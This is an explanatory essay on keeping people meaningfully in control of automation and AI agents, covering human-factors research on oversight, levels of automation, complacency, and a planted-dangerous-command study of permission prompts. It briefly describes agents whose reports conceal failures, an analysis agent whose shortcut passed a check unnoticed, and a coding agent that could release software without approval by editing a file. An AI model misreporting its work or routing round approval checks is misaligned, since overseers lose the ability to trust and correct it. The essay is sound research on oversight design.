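# Designing AI systems that keep people meaningfully in the loop

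## What does it mean to keep a person meaningfully in the loop?

Human oversight of an AI system is the ability of people to notice, understand and correct what the system does. Companies and governments usually promise it by including a "human in the loop", and some laws now require one. But this does not guarantee that the person can do anything useful. They may have stopped paying attention, lack the skill to judge the system's work, or have no practical way to stop it. The problem is older than AI. Researchers in human factors, who study how people work with machines and how to design for that, have found versions of it in aircraft, power stations and military command centres since the Second World War.

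### From thermostats to AI agents

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system performing on its own a function that a person used to perform. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then reads the temperature again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. The idea of a person in the loop goes back at least to 1965, when a review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, according to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026).

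As computers took over more of these cycles, the person's job changed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, called the new arrangement supervisory control, in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, monitors it and occasionally adjusts it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and machinery. They compared the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff who stands between the operator and the process. They also admitted that designers were "neophytes" at building such systems, and that industry and government seemed set on adopting the technology whether or not the design was ready.

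An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or sending messages. The user states a goal in plain language, a language model turns it into a plan, and a layer of software executes the plan using files, passwords and online services. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that the user hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent's plan determines how the task is done. Anyone who uses an agent is therefore a supervisor in the 1984 sense, but of something less predictable than a power station. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures in advance.

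### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the supervisor's position come largely from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives standard definitions. With a human in the loop, a robot can select a target and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot can do both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot acts without any human input.

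The same positions exist in office software. Some AI agents show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The person who answers is in the loop. A user who watches the agent run, ready to stop it, is on the loop. A user who starts the agent at night and reads the result in the morning is out of the loop, at least while the agent works.

Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on how the loop is defined. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A motorist who steers and decides when to switch the system on is in the loop if the loop is defined as driving the car, but on the loop if it is defined as only managing speed and distance.

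DiNapoli's other complaint, that the phrase sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement, matters more here. Human Rights Watch had already counted some weapons with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the operator made no real difference.

### What the person needs

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares the payments. An accounts clerk must approve each payment before it goes out, so the clerk is in the loop by any definition.

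Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person in this position needs four things to reliably reduce risk: causal power (an available action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and how to respond), self-control (the ability to choose that action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (the wish to do the job properly). In everyday terms, the clerk needs attention, information that does not come only from the machine, skill, time, authority to stop the machine, and a reason to make the effort, but it is easy to set up an office that provides none of these.

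A clerk who approves payments soon loses attention because nearly every payment is correct, and by the two-hundredth prompt the clerk clicks without reading. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents. Sterz and colleagues treat it as a loss of self-control and give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders.

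Even an alert clerk may have nothing to check the agent's work against. The approval screen shows the agent's own summary, which states that the supplier is known and the amount matches the order. If the agent misread the invoice, the summary repeats the misreading. Agents also sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures, which is why Mitchell and colleagues think a human in the loop is a solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop". Passi and Singh observed this problem in a biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The right method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group, and because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, the final figures fell within the permitted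 margin. The researchers discovered the error only when they went through the agent's steps.

They could see it because they knew how the analysis should go. Our clerk joined the company after the agent did and has never matched an invoice by hand, so a strange one does not look strange. Sterz and colleagues make the same point about doctors, who are better placed to notice a system's wrong diagnosis if they are expert in the disease themselves. (Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that the work of overseeing wears such expertise away.)

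The person also needs enough time to check. If prompts arrive every eight seconds and opening the original invoice takes a minute, the clerk cannot check each one, however willing and able. With agents, the amount to read can be far out of proportion to the task. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

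An overseer can lack authority even when they have a button for rejecting the system's actions. When the clerk clicks "reject", the payment returns to the queue and the agent submits it again. Only a manager can suspend the agent, and the manager is unavailable because of meetings. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to influence the system. Their examples are stop buttons that do not work and workplaces where everyone ignores the overseer's actions by default.

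Finally, the company rates the clerk on payments cleared per hour and requires a written justification for every rejection, but doesn't penalize wrong approvals. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must file a report after overruling a system will sometimes let a bad output through to avoid filing one. Part of this problem depends on job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that interface designers cannot keep out people with conflicting interests, but says that satisfying and motivating work makes the right intentions more likely.

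Fixing one of these defects does little while the others remain. If the clerk gets the original invoice but still has only eight seconds to read it, the same payments go out. Sterz and colleagues therefore treat all four of their conditions as necessary. They also say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts. Their account is therefore more useful for finding what an overseer lacks than for certifying that the overseer has enough.

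Builders tend to supply the parts of human oversight that are easy to add, and a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. The agent systems that Passi and Singh observed usually offered ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglected the information users need to judge when to intervene. The person at the prompt can then become what Passi and Singh, borrowing a term, call a "moral crumple zone", someone who is likely to be blamed for harm they were poorly placed to prevent.

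### Meaningful human control

The best-known philosophical account of the subject also begins with blame. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had argued that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, so that somebody remains morally responsible for it. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had spelled out what it required of an engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They extended the "process" to include machines and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

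Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, however many layers of software lie in between. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies, seemingly without fail. It was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a payments agent that approves any invoice with a familiar letterhead fails the tracking condition, even in a month when every invoice is genuine.

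Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. Tracing fails here because no single person meets both requirements. The clerk's company could easily have the same problem. The engineers who built the agent might know which invoices it misreads but regard the payments as the customer's business, while the clerk, whose name is on every approval, might not know that it misreads any.

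On this account, a person's presence at the moment of action is neither enough for control nor always necessary. A city might keep driverless cars that cope badly with cyclists under meaningful human control by giving cars and cyclists separate lanes. Control also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon but is still guilty. The account leaves much unsettled, above all whose reasons a system should track and how reliably. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, observes that the concept remains vague and contested in law. The account adds to the clerk's six needs by considering the whole chain, including the people who designed the agent and the managers who set the clerk's targets.

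### Better than the person, or better than both?

Another question is what the person contributes to the work itself. Substitution means using a machine to do what a person did, so that the person is no longer needed for it. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Complementarity means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

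A clerk checking 100 invoices for fraud might judge 70 correctly alone and 80 with an AI's advice, while the AI alone judges 85 correctly. This is augmentation because the advice improves the clerk's performance, but it isn't complementarity because the company would have done better using the AI alone.

If the clerk overrules the AI on 15 invoices, correcting 5 errors but replacing 10 correct answers with wrong ones, the pair scores 85 + 5 − 10 = 80, where 85 is the AI's score alone. Good advice has made a less accurate clerk much more accurate, but complementarity here would require the clerk to correct more errors than they introduce, so they must be able to tell *when* the AI is wrong. A design can provide good advice without improving that ability.

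Complementarity does occur. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites an experiment on classifying pictures of birds in which people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A team may also average two estimates or settle on an answer that neither member had proposed, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes. But the bird result is not typical. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pools experiments with generative AI, found augmentation on average and no complementarity.

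Augmentation alone can still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues mention work that nobody can fully automate for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and cases where an AI does not align with human values. In such cases the person is there to catch failures that the accuracy score doesn't measure. But an employer who compares 85 with 80 sees a reason to drop the clerk, and the clerk's salary is another. Keeping the clerk and making the role meaningful is more expensive still, because it requires slower approvals, access to the original documents, training, and the right to halt the agent while somebody checks its work. Passi and Singh find that the market currently tends to reward agents that finish work seamlessly over agents whose work people can inspect. We therefore need to find out whether a design can supply the conditions that meaningful oversight needs, and whether anyone will keep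 paying for it.

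## How much of a task should be automated, and which parts?

The company with the payments agent could have bought software that automates less. The software might flag the invoices that match no order and leave the rest to the clerk, or it might recommend each payment and leave the clerk to make it. Since the 1970s, human factors researchers have tried to put such options in order and measure how each affects the person. Their orderings are still used, but their measurements are harder to apply because most come from students doing simplified tasks.

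### Levels and stages

The best-known scale comes from a report on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator and a computer could share control of a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms. At the time people tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Sheridan and Verplank instead described ten levels, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, gives in a later, shortened form:

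| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it "decides" to |
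| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The clerk who approves every payment works at level 5. A person "on the loop" is roughly at level 6, and from level 7 upwards the person is out of the loop at the moment of action. These top levels differ only in whether the person ever hears what happened, a distinction the loop vocabulary doesn't make. The scale offers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, mentions critics who complained of this and replies that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design.

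Endsley and Kiris (1995) used a shorter scale, with five levels, in an experiment where volunteers did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. At the first level the person worked alone. At the second the system made suggestions, at the third it decided and acted with the person's consent, at the fourth it acted unless the person vetoed, and at the fifth it did everything. When the expert system then failed, people with poorer situation awareness (a grasp of what was going on, what it meant and what was likely to happen next) took longer to make decisions by themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that automation had turned people from active participants into passive recipients of information. According to Gawron, the share of correct responses was highest among those who had worked manually and lowest among those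 who had used full automation.

Both scales are mainly about who makes the decision. But a machine can also do much of the work that comes before a decision, or only the work that comes after it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The machine can have anything from low to high authority at each stage. Take a hospital system that watches patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

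| Stage | Low authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Displays every reading for a nurse to look through | Shows only the readings it selects |
| Analysing it | Plots how each reading has changed | Reports that the patient has sepsis |
| Choosing an action | Lists possible treatments | Selects one drug and dose |
| Carrying it out | Fills in the order for a doctor to send | Starts the infusion pump |

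A hospital can automate diagnosis and treatment to different degrees. It might let the system make the diagnosis and leave the treatment entirely to the doctor, or have the doctor make the diagnosis and let the system choose the drug automatically.

Researchers combine stages and levels into the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, counting both the stages it handles and its authority in each. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it has more authority at the same stage, the same authority at a later stage, or more authority at a later stage. This definition ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't determine whether a system that diagnoses with full authority and stops there is more or less automated than one that lists a few treatments but leaves the diagnosis to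 the doctor.

### The higher the tree, the harder the fall

Individual experiments had produced conflicting results on whether more automation leaves people less able to cope when the machine fails, and most were too small to settle the question. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included process control, air traffic control and supervising drones.

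Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by outcome. Conditions whose outcomes did not differ significantly received tied ranks. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance is better at the highest than at the other two, which are tied. Performance rises with automation in two of the three possible pairs of conditions and is tied in the third, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. They then averaged the taus across experiments.

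Performance was better with more automation while the automation worked, with an average tau of +0.51 over 16 experiments. When it broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34, nine experiments). Situation awareness also fell with more automation (−0.29), though only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a loss and two found a gain. People tended to report a lower workload, but the trend was weak and just missed statistical significance.

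Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) explains that the tree stands while the automation is correct and falls when the automation fails, and a taller tree falls harder. The averages support the direction of the effect but not its size, because a rank correlation treats a two-second delay and a lost aircraft alike if both are statistically significant.

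The meta-analysis found that each step up in automation seemed to add some risk, so no middle level brought most of the benefit with little of the risk. Designers had hoped for such a level, and some earlier experiments had suggested one. The risk appeared to jump when systems went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that making a choice keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they come up with them than when they only read them. For example, a doctor who receives only a diagnosis has to think about the patient's condition to pick a treatment, whereas one who also receives a recommended treatment can sign off on it without doing so.

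The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers looked for it after seeing the main results, and at least two of the six experiments had no measure of performance after a breakdown, so the striking −0.90 comes from very few studies. Another experiment puts the cost elsewhere. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had 30 people do a simulated control task in which the person, the computer or both could generate options, choose one and carry it out. Automating the last step helped most in normal running and hurt recovery after a failure. Automating the choice, which the boundary hypothesis would treat as the dangerous step, was followed by *higher* situation awareness and lower workload, though performance improved only slightly. (When person and computer generated options jointly,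 they did worse than either did alone.)

Both results support having people do part of the task themselves if they may have to take over. The results conflict on whether letting the machine make the decisions is harmful in itself.

### The dispute over a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study process control, doubted that these findings applied to expert workplaces at all. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone but students. In those four, more automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots, worsened that of military personnel doing an unfamiliar drone task, and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, had measured how well people worked by hand after the automation failed, and it found no effect.

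Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed realistic procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system, using a computer support system that came in a manual version and three more automated ones. At some point a valve failed to close, and the researchers measured how well the crew dealt with it. After each scenario, they assessed situation awareness by asking operators which plant readings had been important. By this measure, situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear.

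Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most damaging is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in this experiment the valve failed while the support system kept working. A crew with more working support might well deal with a stuck valve better. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have found a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails.

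Their other objections are about how much can be concluded from the results. The questionnaire tested whether operators knew that a valve's position was important, but not whether they knew if the valve was open. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled the failure. The operators also reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports little weight because performance had not changed, but Wickens and colleagues thought that experts' views of their own work deserved more weight.

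The reply argues convincingly that the simulator study cannot refute the lumberjack effect, because the study did not test it. But the study is still relevant to plant designers deciding how much to automate, because it found no sign that more automation of procedures made crews worse at dealing with a fault in the plant. The reply also offered no new evidence from experts. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and call the question open.

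Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation safety events to argue that the usual definition is too narrow. A program can do what its designers intended and still endanger an aircraft because a faulty sensor gave it a false reading. Experiments seldom include cases like this, where no part of the automation itself has broken. A wider definition would cover many real accidents, but it would cover the stuck valve only if the valve had also misled the support system.

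### What a level cannot tell a designer

Kaber, who developed one of the scales with Endsley, worried that experiments gave inconsistent results and that models of how a person processes information might not describe what operators do in complex systems. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, calls for descriptions of how people actually respond to different levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks. Kaber would keep the levels for now because they are convenient and designers have no good replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can address some of these concerns.

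Jamieson and Skraaning would consider abandoning the levels of automation. They think a model that predicts poorly after decades of work probably has the wrong concepts, and that adding detail will not help. They also cite practitioners who tried the levels and dropped them. Several airlines began with strict definitions of levels for the cockpit, then found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit any ordered scale. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the levels asked if anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

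A further objection is that a level describes the machine's share of the work but not how person and machine work together. Two hospitals might run the same sepsis system at level 5. In one, the doctor sees the patient and can ask the system which readings led to its recommendation. In the other, a doctor on another floor gets a drug name and an "approve" button. Only the first doctor has much chance of catching a mistake. Jamieson and Skraaning met a similar problem when they helped plan highly automated nuclear plants. Research on levels gave them no useful guidance on whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represented the rest, or on whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to it.

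Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes people's work instead of merely replacing part of it, and can give them new coordination tasks. So the framework does not depend on the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a step and leave the rest of the job unchanged. But a designer who uses only the table of levels can easily forget the warning. The levels and stages help identify exactly what a company proposes to automate, but they are much less reliable for predicting how well people will do the remaining work.

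### Shifting the work back and forth

The systems described so far divide the work in a fixed way. In adaptive automation, the division changes during the task. A controller, for example, might get more help when traffic is heavy and take work back when it is light. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley treats the level of automation as something that can change over time for a given task. Researchers call a system adaptive if the computer makes the change and adaptable if the person does. They hope that changing the division will avoid the lumberjack trade-off by giving people enough practice and involvement to be ready when the machine fails.

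*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies published since 2000 that compared adaptive or adaptable systems with fixed automation or manual work. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Workload improved by about 0.50, task performance by about 0.35, and safety by about 0.30, though "safety" mostly meant laboratory stand-ins such as situation awareness and recovery from failures. Trust rose by about 0.40, with more variation.

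The benefits seem to depend on what triggers the change in automation. Johnson found the largest gains when the system responded to the person's state, such as signs of overload, and moderate gains when it responded to events, such as an emergency. Systems that stepped in when the person's performance dropped had the smallest and least consistent benefits. Some people found these systems stressful, apparently because losing control after a mistake felt like a reprimand. Johnson recommends that the system show which mode it is in and why, and that people be able to override it quickly.

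These figures deserve caution. They are rounded, and the 95% intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which would be an odd coincidence for three outcomes measured in different sets of studies. The promised statistics on how much the studies disagreed are missing, as are the results of individual studies, so a reader cannot check the averages. The paper also combines comparisons against manual work with comparisons against fixed automation. Adaptive help can be expected to lighten the load of someone who previously had no help, so a designer choosing between adaptive and fixed automation needs the second comparison by itself.

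The evidence is weakest on how well people do the task by hand after using automation, which would matter most for someone who has to take over. Only two of the studies tested this. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills goes beyond these results. The case for adaptive automation is stronger on workload, though a meta-analysis with published data would make it more secure.

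### Agents that change level from one action to the next

An AI agent may have a different level of authority for each action. The payments agent could read any invoice without asking, pay known suppliers and report afterwards (level 7), wait for approval before paying a new one (level 5), and only recommend a change to a supplier's bank details (level 4). The agent then has no single level of automation, for much the same reason that the airlines' ladders failed. The company should instead ask how automated each kind of action is.

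The four stages show how little an approval may cover. At level 5, by the time the clerk sees the prompt, the agent has already picked out the relevant documents, interpreted them and settled on a payment, and the clerk can only say yes or no. If making choices keeps people aware of the situation, confirming someone else's choice may not be enough. The company could instead have the agent show the invoice beside the order, mark any mismatch and let the clerk decide what to pay. This would be slower, and no experiment described here tested it with agents, but it follows from the best-supported part of the older research. The delay is easiest to justify for payments that are large or hard to reverse.

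Ranking systems by degree of automation works poorly for AI agents. One agent might search the company's files freely but ask before each payment, while another sees only the invoices the clerk gives it but pays them without asking. The first has more authority in gathering information and the second in making payments. The ranking cannot order them, so nobody can use the lumberjack results to tell which agent will leave the clerk worse off.

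Agents also fail differently from earlier automation. In most of the experiments behind the −0.34, the automation stopped and people had to resume a task they could do by hand. An agent that goes wrong often keeps working and delivers a plausible result, as with the agent that let one fruit fly stand for the whole group. The person must first notice the error, which the complacency described in the next section can make harder. Even a person who notices may be unable to take over, because the agent has processed 4,000 invoices since the morning or written a program that nobody else has read.

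Research on adaptive automation also doesn't settle how an agent's authority should vary. A rule that lets an agent make routine payments alone but requires it to stop and ask about unusual ones resembles an event trigger, which did fairly well in Johnson's review. But participants in those experiments were already working on the task when control returned to them, whereas an agent's user may be in a meeting or asleep when the prompt arrives.

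Finally, an agent's authority is hard to set in advance because the agent plans as it goes. A company might let a coding agent edit files freely but require approval before it releases software to customers. If one of those files controls when releases happen, the agent can trigger a release by editing it, and no one will be asked to approve it.

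## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

By the end of a good month, the clerk has approved 4,000 of the agent's payments, and every one that anybody looked into was correct. The clerk has other work waiting, so they don't open the next invoice. This is complacency if the agent's error rate justifies opening it. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Pilots and accident investigators used the word for years before anyone measured its effect on performance.

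### Watching a machine while doing something else

The first measurements came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people did several jobs at once in four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to notice those themselves.

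For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the changeable one.

A good record can't be the whole explanation, because some of the constant routines were consistently poor. Users of the changeable routine also didn't simply have more reason to check it, since on average it was no worse than a mixture of the two constant ones. But each of its good spells was followed by a bad one, which regularly reminded them that it could fail, and users of the constant routines got no such reminder.

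In a second condition, the participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they caught the misses very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing. So people could see the malfunctions when they looked. Boredom is also a poor explanation, at least over half an hour, because people who only monitored had the duller job and did it better. The trouble appeared when other tasks competed for their attention.

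People who use AI agents are normally in that situation. They delegate work to an agent so they can do something else, and the agent's reliability looks much the same from day to day.

### Two kinds of error, one cause

Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor equipment. Separate studies of people who receive advice from a machine found automation bias, which means following the advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, when other evidence was available. Many researchers treated this as a decision-making bias, like the mental shortcuts that psychologists have found in other settings. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both literatures in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both.

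One explanation is that people with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need it. A task that a machine handles well rarely seems to need attention, so they check it less, and when the machine fails, they aren't looking at the screen that shows the failure. Advice from a machine can have a similar effect on someone who is looking at the right screen. Once the machine has given an answer, the question seems settled, and the person at most glances at the rest of the evidence.

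Automation bias produces errors of omission and errors of commission. If the sepsis system from the previous section sounds no alarm and a nurse overlooks a patient whose chart shows a high fever and falling blood pressure, the nurse has made an error of omission. A doctor who prescribes a drug the system recommends, despite an allergy recorded on the same chart, has made an error of commission.

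The difference matters for AI agents because permission prompts protect only against errors of commission. A prompt appears when the agent proposes an action. If the payments agent overlooks an invoice or fails to notice that a supplier has billed twice, it proposes no action and the clerk gets no prompt. The clerk can find the omission only by checking without a cue, which is the kind of checking that people in the flight simulation stopped doing.

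Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. These findings are what one would expect if attention is the cause. Telling people to check carefully doesn't remove the other tasks competing for their attention, and an expert's knowledge of what a fault looks like helps only if the expert is looking. A second approver may not help much either, if each approver assumes that the other has read the invoice.

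The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. They may have assumed that unmarked areas were clear, which would make the missed cancers errors of omission. Six readers are too few to support a general rule about experts, but the result counts against the idea that a hospital can avoid the problem by giving the software only to its most skilled readers.

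### When is it sensible not to look?

Checking everything isn't always worthwhile. Suppose checking a payment costs the company 50 cents of a clerk's time and catches nine out of ten wrong payments, and a wrong payment costs $1,000 on average. If *p* is the chance that a payment is wrong, a check saves *p* × 0.9 × $1,000 on average. This is more than the 50 cents the check costs when *p* is above 1 in 1,800.

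If the agent gets one payment in 500 wrong, each check saves $1.80 on average, and the clerk should open every invoice. At one error in 10,000, a check saves nine cents, so the clerk should let most invoices through. A clerk who rarely checks an excellent agent is therefore not complacent, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

But the clerk doesn't know *p*, and a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. As a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* correct results in a row, an error rate as high as 3/*n* is still plausible (it is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Even if the clerk had thoroughly checked all 4,000 payments and found no errors, the error rate could be as high as 1 in 1,333, which would still make checking worthwhile. Only the payments the clerk actually checked count towards *n*. If the clerk checked 300 invoices and approved the rest without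 looking, the error rate could be as high as 1 in 100, or 18 times the break-even point.

Unchecked payments make this worse, because an unnoticed mistake looks like a correct payment. As the clerk checks less, the agent's apparent record improves, which seems to justify checking even less. The record gets worse only when a supplier complains or money disappears.

Sensible sparse checking would also focus on the riskiest items. A change to a supplier's bank details is more likely to be wrong than the electricity bill, and an error would lose more money, so the clerk should spend the saved minutes there. Someone who has slipped into clicking "approve" treats both the same. Skipping a check can be reasonable for the clerk but bad for the company, because checking takes the clerk's time and the company bears the loss from a missed error.

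To show that people check too little, then, a researcher needs a case where the right answer is known and looking is cheap.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, originally asked the user's permission before running many kinds of command. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace these prompts on most of its subscription plans with a program that reviews each action automatically. Anthropic published its evidence in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

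Users had been approving 97% of the prompts. Anthropic suspected that many were clicking by reflex, but most commands are safe and deserve approval, so the figure couldn't settle the matter. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described to them as a coding study. They worked on a project set up for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the evaluation concerned. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approval had no harmful effect, because only the displayed text was different.)

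Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command and the rest approved it. Testers who saw it early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a psychological explanation that fits this pattern. They distinguish fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and note that people tend to use the fast kind for routine decisions and don't easily switch in the middle of a task. The dangerous command required such a switch, and the only sign of this in the prompt was the wording of the command itself.

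With this many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The planted command also solves the problem with the 97%, because approving it was definitely a mistake, though it is less clear what kind.

The early figure is more surprising because five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the start of a session, before many prompts could have worn them down. Some may have brought the habit of clicking from their ordinary work. Others may have read the command without recognizing the danger. The flight simulation could separate these explanations because some participants had nothing to do but monitor. Anthropic reports no equivalent, such as a group of testers who had to judge the same commands in isolation.

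The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and the project existed only for the study. Those who assumed that nothing in it could do real harm were right, and had good reason to get on with the task. Programmers would probably check commands more carefully if their own company's database were at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and one dangerous command per session may be far more than programmers see in ordinary work. These differences could raise or lower the catch rate, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often working programmers catch dangerous commands.

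Complacency is the most likely explanation for at least part of the fall from 17% to 5%. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognize. But the two percentages come from different people. Each tester saw one planted command, and those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have always clicked faster or may have given the agent longer tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in this group or whether the command's position was randomized.

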